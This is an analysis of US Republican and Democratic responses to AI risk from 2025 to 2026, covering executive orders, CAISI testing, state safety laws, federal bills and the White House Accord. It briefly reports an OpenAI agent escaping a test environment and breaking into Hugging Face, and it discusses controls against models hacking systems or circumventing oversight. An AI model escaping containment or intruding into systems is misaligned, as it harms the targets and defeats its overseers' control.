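On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Joe Biden's AI order, Donald Trump signed his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed America's "global AI dominance". Congress had passed no law to protect Biden's measures, so the new administration could choose which to keep.

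### What happened to Biden's measures

The reporting duties ended with the order, so companies no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs, though they still could. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports routine, but it was not final when Biden left office.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept the institute's testing work. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. But CAISI would still evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list did not include loss of control. CAISI also had to guard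 American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, credited the institute's survival partly to support from lawmakers in both parties (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The institute's testing agreements covered more companies under Trump than under Biden. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the first ones in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. CAISI renegotiated them to match the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that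 testers can see what a model can do. The agreements were easy to keep because they were voluntary, and they gave companies a single point of contact in the government.

Only some of Biden's controls on chip exports survived. The last of them, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have extended limits on AI chips to much of the world. The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In March 2026 the department withdrew its latest draft. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration.

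The older chip rules remained in effect, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted, but Trump later loosened them. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Officials had previously refused such sales by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they consider each application on its merits. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and a product's shipments to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. Both the strict and the loose version rest on the same statute, signed by Trump in 2018, which lets the president decide whether to restrict chip exports.

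The new administration kept the measures that served aims it already had, such as finding weapons risks and staying ahead of China, and scrapped those that put new duties on American companies. Testing still had a budget and a purpose, but it had no legal force, and concern about loss of control was no longer part of the case for it.

### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance gave the new administration's first major speech on AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", and promised to avoid excessive regulation and remove ideological bias from AI. His best-known line, quoted in the Washington Times (2025), was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The Associated Press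 (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not.

Vance stopped short of denial in the speech, adding that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). In a New York Times interview that May, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, and was worried about such things. But far more Republicans will have heard about the speech than about the interview, and in the speech he treated "safety" as the other side's word.

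The administration was more willing to discuss danger in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recognised that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" (Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). Those risks included new kinds of cyberattack and help with building weapons of mass destruction, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. The administration directed CAISI to test frontier models for them. This puts the administration at step 3 of the scale, because it acknowledged catastrophic misuse but set no binding rule for developers.

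Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed the plan's call for research into AI interpretability (how models work inside), control (how to keep them obedient) and robustness (how to make them reliable). Such research would help prevent loss of control, but the plan justified it mainly by the needs of defence and intelligence agencies, which can't use systems that behave unpredictably.

### Did Biden's order turn Republicans against AI safety?

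People who campaign for AI safety disagree about whether Biden's order caused the Republican opposition. Some blame his use of an executive order, which has no sponsors in Congress, so no Republican had helped to write it or had reason to defend it. They think advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties, especially as the order could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Lee's finding that senators divide more when a president takes a position supports their view. So does the survival of the testing institute under a new name, which suggests that Republicans objected less to the policy than to the fact that it was Biden's.

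Others think Republican opposition predated Biden's order and that the order did not make it permanent. In 2021, Republican state legislators were much less willing than Democrats to regulate AI formally, and votes on state AI bills were dividing by party before the order. On this view, Republicans disliked regulation in general and wanted to reject Biden's record, but had no settled objection to work on catastrophic risk. Some soon sponsored such work. In May 2025, for example, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers. Defenders of the order add that Congress was unlikely to act soon, and that making companies report bad test results gives them a reason to fix the problems.

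Biden's executive order probably made an existing division worse. It gave Republicans a document to campaign against and tied model testing to their quarrel with him over free speech. But waiting for Republican sponsors might have produced nothing. Neither party's leadership adopted the senators' April 2024 framework on extreme AI risks, although it had two Republican authors.

### The fight over state laws

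With Biden's order gone, states were writing most of the new rules, and the administration's allies in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Supporters argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

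Senate rules bar such bills from including provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, lists the opponents: members of both parties in Congress, legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

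Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed on a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those that protect children online and a Tennessee law against AI copies of musicians' voices. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics expected companies to use that condition against almost any rule. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision.

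The Senate deleted the ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The one vote against deletion came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill. Cruz voted for deletion, although he told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The parties agreed far less than the vote suggests. Hours earlier the ban had seemed likely to survive, and once Blackburn withdrew, its supporters had no reason to go on record for a measure that was going to fail. The debate was also about children, musicians and states' rights, not extreme risk. Senators rejected a plan to cancel state laws without putting any federal protection in their place.

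The White House sought a ban again that autumn, as part of the annual defence bill, and House Republican leaders supported it. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was doubtful. "Both sides are kind of dug in," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. The final bill left the ban out. Adding an AI clause to the defence bill had worked for the catastrophic risk law of 2022, which hardly anyone opposed, but it was not enough to pass a ban that was still in dispute.

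Trump then acted alone, ordering the attorney general on 11 December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, 2025). The commerce secretary had to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband money. In the order, Trump criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination by name but did not mention catastrophic risk. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

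In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome, with exceptions for matters such as child protection, and advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The dispute in Congress remained much the same, because states would lose power over AI development and the framework proposed no federal safety regime for frontier models.

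### Republicans against the White House

Several prominent Republicans resisted. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed state AI rules in December 2025, largely about children, privacy and data centres, and argued that an executive order could not stop a state from legislating. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The White House told Utah's lawmakers in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass. Legislators in this safely Republican state had been ready to regulate until the White House intervened, which shows how much a party's leader can influence whether a policy goes ahead.

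Blackburn and DeSantis were concerned mainly about children, artists and the power of technology companies, and were not acknowledging extreme risk. Blackburn later proposed a national AI law of her own. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went further in September 2025, when he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would make developers submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and forbid them to release a model without taking part. Developers that broke the rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

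The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department would have to study how likely these models are to cause harm, including by escaping human control or helping an enemy, and then propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include nationalising some AI systems. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill is a step 5 proposal that covers both misuse and loss of control, but it commits only its two sponsors, since neither party's Senate leadership took it up.

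### California and New York pass safety laws

On the day Hawley and Blumenthal announced their bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had dropped the parts that worried Newsom most. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of danger. It doesn't forbid a company to release a dangerous model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and causes mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, so the law reaches step 5 on loss of control as well as misuse.

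New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. California's SB 53 is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties, because Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in each chamber and could have passed it without any Republican votes.

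Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state laws, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The final version dropped the original's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois lawmakers passed a third law in May 2026, which adds outside audits. All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, but New York's vote suggests that Republicans did not always oppose safety rules.

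### Rival campaign funds

In November 2025, Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology investors and executives, announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, the Democratic Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future planned to use $100 million to "reshape the political environment", according to Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz committed $25 million for 2025 and another $25 million for 2026. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is also a backer.

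Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First to support candidates who want safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because they can refer to money pledged, donated or spent on advertisements. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but non-profit groups such as Public First's advocacy arm can keep most of their donors private. The filings also show that in 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, rather than to either fund.

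Both funds support candidates from both parties, but their spending could still make cross-party agreement harder. Politicians in either party who sponsor a safety law can expect well-funded opposition, perhaps in their own primary. A party leader who hasn't taken a position can offer them little protection there.

### The White House changes course

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better than any before it at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months began to speak of them more seriously, and some considered requiring approval before release, as the government does for new medicines (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). On 4 May, news outlets reported that Trump might order checks on new models, and the next day CAISI announced its additional testing agreements (Axios,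 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

Also on 4 May, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, called in The New York Times for the parties to cooperate. According to a summary by AI Law Wiki (2026), they wrote that they disagreed on plenty but wanted tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits for frontier models. The article is good evidence that people from rival administrations can agree on both a danger and a measure to address it. But neither man could commit a party to these policies, and Trump had loosened the chip controls they wanted to tighten.

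The White House invited AI executives to a late May signing ceremony for an executive order on AI, then abruptly called it off (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) attributes the delay to worries about stifling innovation. Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June. The main change cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

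Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop secret tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

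The order deals with cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control, and a later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. But it let Republicans comfortably give warnings that a year earlier would have sounded more like those of Biden's officials. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), for example, issued a paper on the order explaining that AI models can find unknown vulnerabilities and carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input".

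The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. Bullock called this a "de facto licensing regime", based on powers that Congress had not designed for AI and imposed without due process for the company. Trump's administration had gone further against a single model than Biden's order allowed, but it left no settled rule for the next company to follow or the next president to inherit.

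### The draft Great American AI Act

A bipartisan group in the House proposed a more orderly system. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Obernolte had supported the ten-year ban on state laws and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her.

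The draft borrows many of its duties from the state laws it would replace.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published plan for catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
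| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent risks |
| Independent audits | No | No | Twice a year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per day |

The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to manage the risk that a model they use internally circumvents oversight. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, CAISI would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year for three years. It would also have a basis in statute for the first time, although its authority would end three years after the act passed.

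In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the national standards.

Bullock, who works on AI safety law, thought this was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but still opposed it as written. Its main advantage is that federal agencies can write detailed rules, which state governments are poorly equipped to do. California's law, for example, lets xAI comply by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. A federal agency could set a minimum standard. It could also refuse to license lenient auditors, whom companies would otherwise have good reason to hire because the companies pay for the audits.

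Bullock objected to the preemption clause, which courts would probably read broadly. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might count as regulating development if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. The draft would also block new state laws until 2029, however capable AI became. Bullock suggested that federal rules on catastrophic risk replace only the state laws on that subject.

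Other critics objected to the draft for incompatible reasons. Carson called its preemption clause a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft for addressing loss of control but wanted the states to keep their powers. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, supported the effort in general but found the audits too aggressive. Two union leaders answered with a "hard no", and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

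The draft combined a shared account of the danger with a binding measure, which neither party's 2024 platform had done. But it was not a cross-party consensus. When Bullock wrote in July 2026, its sponsors had not formally introduced it, and neither Obernolte nor Trahan appeared to have their party leadership's backing. Even if Congress had passed it that year, CAISI's authority and the block on state laws would both have expired in 2029, the first year of the next presidential term, so a new government could have let both lapse.

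## American parties respond to warnings from the AI companies, September to December 2026

In July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party formally introduced their draft, renamed the FRONTIER Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. More than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

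Even so, until early September much of the AI debate in Washington was about data centres and their electricity use. Then people inside the AI companies gave much blunter warnings, and reporters began asking party leaders whether AI threatened humanity.

### The warnings and the first replies

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We must pace the frontier". By 14 September, leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI were also calling for a slower race, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Some of these companies' leaders had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but it did not include a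 call to slow down.

In Ireland on 13 September, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, no different from the Russia investigation or his impeachments (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

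This statement explicitly denied the risks of loss of control and extinction, and it came from the person who in practice speaks for the Republican Party. But Trump's administration had accepted since July 2025 that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction. The party's position was therefore step 3 on the scale, combined with a partial denial.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar", argued instead that if the companies thought the race was too fast, they could slow themselves down. Some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. Someone could accept Sacks's argument without believing that AI is safe. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, which is a reason to want a rule that binds them all.

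Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed with Sacks that the companies could slow down without Congress. He rejected a moratorium, which he said would end America's lead over China, and proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies.

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted to "slow down the pace of development" to avoid a potentially catastrophic outcome, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. Jeffries went further than Chuck Schumer, who in 2023 asked experts about such dangers without saying they were real. But Jeffries had no agreed policy, and called House Democrats to a meeting on 15 September to discuss one. Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

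Some Republicans sounded more like Jeffries than like Trump. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", and he and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill to make developers submit advanced models for testing. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Neither Hawley nor Rogers could commit the party, but Rogers evidently thought a Republican candidate in a closely divided state could say this seven weeks before an election.

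### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

The Senate bill with the best prospects came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, reports that Klobuchar said on 30 July that the two of them would advance the new bill "immediately" after the August recess. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes the bill largely to the Anthropic researcher's resignation, which may have added urgency but came after work on the bill had begun.

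Cruz said the bill's purpose was to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Those are risks from people misusing AI, whereas the September warnings were largely about AI systems that nobody could control. The narrow scope probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support, since they could do so without contradicting Trump's "hoax" post.

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the terms under discussion on 11 September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. According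 to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

On 10 September, Gold's sources called the bill the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators were again divided over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or weapons development. She also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

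In *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026), Thune described two remaining disputes. The bill would let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, while Democrats wanted to make testing compulsory. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to have rulemaking authority, the power to write detailed regulations that companies must obey. Thune feared that this would give the executive branch too much power.

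Cantwell wanted to give more rulemaking power to a department run by Trump's appointee, and the Senate leader of Trump's own party resisted. If they had been seeking party advantage, each would have taken the opposite position, so the disagreement seems to have been about regulation itself, which Republican state legislators were already less willing to support in 2021.

Time was also short, because the House had only one week in session before the midterm elections of 3 November. On 16 September, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before then was "essentially shut". On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election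 and the start of the new Congress in January.

In October, Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it. Anthropic's warnings had helped persuade politicians that they needed to act, but the company had a stake in what the law would require, so a party could believe the warnings and still reject the draft.

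The three senators seem to have kept negotiating after the standstill. Later in October, Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl News report that the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted the law to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", presumably a continuing power to have models blocked. The account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources.

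Thune's part in the talks still matters for cross-party consensus. In 2024 and 2025, senators from both parties had written bills on extreme risk, but neither party's leadership adopted them. This time the Republican leader was one of the negotiators. The bill had no equivalent commitment from the Democrats, because Klobuchar did not lead her party in the Senate and was still trying to win over Cantwell and Chris Coons in late September.

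### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a much stricter bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) names no Republican sponsor. Sanders had shared a platform with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, at an AI conference in Washington the week before, but Bannon has no vote in Congress.

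The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems.

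Its definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which is harder to apply. A court might have to decide whether a model that outperforms people at mathematics but not at running a business is illegal. Trump's order renaming AI adds to the confusion, because he also asked Congress to make "Super Intelligence" the legal name for the whole technology. Under that usage, people who read a headline about banning superintelligence could think it meant banning chatbots.

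Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, are at step 5 on loss of control, but they speak only for the party's progressive wing. Other Democrats had quite different ideas. Ro Khanna, who had asked Newsom to veto California's safety bill in 2024, now wanted the government to certify new models and create a federal agency to oversee AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee with the power to summon witnesses. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a bill in July that would require the most powerful systems to have a "kill switch".

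Jeffries cited Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act as an example of what Democrats were doing, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that the act's limits on state laws had made it unpopular with some Democrats. The party had come closer to agreeing on the danger than on what to do about it. Some Democrats wanted to stop companies from building the most advanced systems, and others wanted audits that would let the companies continue.

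### The White House Accord

Johnson got his meeting on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord's title refers to AI in general.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised to establish:

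1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator outside the company assesses the controls.
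4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord covers misuse and, without using the term, part of loss of control, because it asks companies to prevent their models from breaking into other companies' computers. Such break-ins are an early form of the problem Trump dismissed fifteen days before signing the Accord, when he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

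Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. Both could accept the text because it left open whether to legislate.

### Trump's statements after the Accord

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge fitted an administration that accepted AI's dangers mainly as threats to national security. Trahan had warned against this in September, arguing that the Commerce Department should be responsible for AI safety, in public view, and that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

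In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). On 3 December the White House announced the Accord's deadlines. The first gave the companies until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

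Trump could consistently favour "guardrails" and oppose "robust regulation" if the first means controls that companies run themselves and the second means a law that forces them to. Thune had interpreted his position in much this way in September, when he told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, preferred companies to find ways of securing their own systems, and was reacting partly to public "paranoia and noise". So Trump's tone and his readiness to involve the government changed more than his view of legislation did. His acceptance of guardrails in general also did not mean he had withdrawn his denial that AI could destroy humanity.

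### Did Republicans in Congress follow Trump?

The September record shows little sign that Trump's "hoax" post made Republicans in Congress more dismissive of the danger. The post should have done so if they were taking their cues from him.

| Date in 2026 | Trump | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Critics are raising "things that won't happen" | Johnson would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution" |
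| 14–15 September | AI destroying humanity is a "hoax" | Thune: "Congress has a job to do". Johnson: "we may need to do something", then companies "can self-regulate". Tillis rejects the word "hoax" |
| 23 September | Still resisting calls for more oversight | Thune: "the threats are real" |
| 29 September | Signs the voluntary Accord | Cruz is "frustrated" that senators have no agreed bill |

Thune became more explicit while Trump was at his most dismissive. When asked on 14 September whether AI was an existential threat, Thune spoke only of "potential consequential risks". Nine days later he said the threats were real, though he complained of "fear mongering". Thom Tillis, who was retiring and had little to fear from Trump, objected to the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to take the lead. Johnson came closest to following Trump. On 14 September he said Congress might have to act, and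 a day later he said the companies could regulate themselves and that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. But he had already made similar points on 13 September, before Trump's post.

Over the following two months Trump seemed to move towards Thune's position. The two had discussed AI privately a few weeks before 23 September, but the order of events doesn't show that Thune persuaded him. Both men were responding to the same hacking incidents, warnings from executives and approaching election, any of which could have changed what they said. Politicians also often settle their positions in private before announcing them.

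For the Accord, there is direct evidence that work began before September. The Financial Times reported on 1 July that the White House was in "advanced talks" with AI companies about voluntary safety standards, and Bloomberg reported on 17 July that it was considering an independent regulator to vet models, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump's June order on cybersecurity may therefore have done more to bring about the Accord than anything Thune or Amodei said in September.

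The statements of a few senators also do not show what the Republican Party as a whole thought. Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, and Congress held no vote on a frontier safety bill that would have made the other Republican senators take a position. Such a vote would be a better test of Trump's influence, especially if he announced his position shortly before it.

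### Plans for January 2027

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then expires. The FRONTIER Act, the kill switch bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Sanders–Casar bill would have to be reintroduced. Lieu had privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won the House in the midterms. Such a committee could investigate and hold hearings without Republican agreement, but most laws would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Basu, writing in September, thought consensus on federal regulation would probably remain almost unimaginable until early 2029, whoever won control of Congress.

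In September, Russell Fry, a Republican from South Carolina, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, were setting up a bipartisan House group, the Innovators Caucus, to represent small AI businesses. One of its aims is to start work on a federal framework for regulating AI. Subramanyam also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, whose main duties fall only on large companies. The caucus could help such a law pass by assuring small firms that it won't affect them, or weaken it by treating regulation mainly as a burden on business. As with the AI caucuses of 2017 and 2019, joining does not commit a member's party to any position.

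The 2028 presidential election was already affecting the debate among Democrats. On 18 September, Gavin Newsom ordered California's officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI on 22 September. According to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), Sanders wanted candidates to "start talking about it now". Competing to be toughest on AI could lead the party to make the binding promise missing from its 2024 platform. It could also lead Republican voters to see extreme risk as a Democratic cause, as they seem to have come to see climate change.

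### What could outlast Trump

The Accord is voluntary, so Trump's successor could not enforce it, and a competitor founded next year would not have agreed to it.

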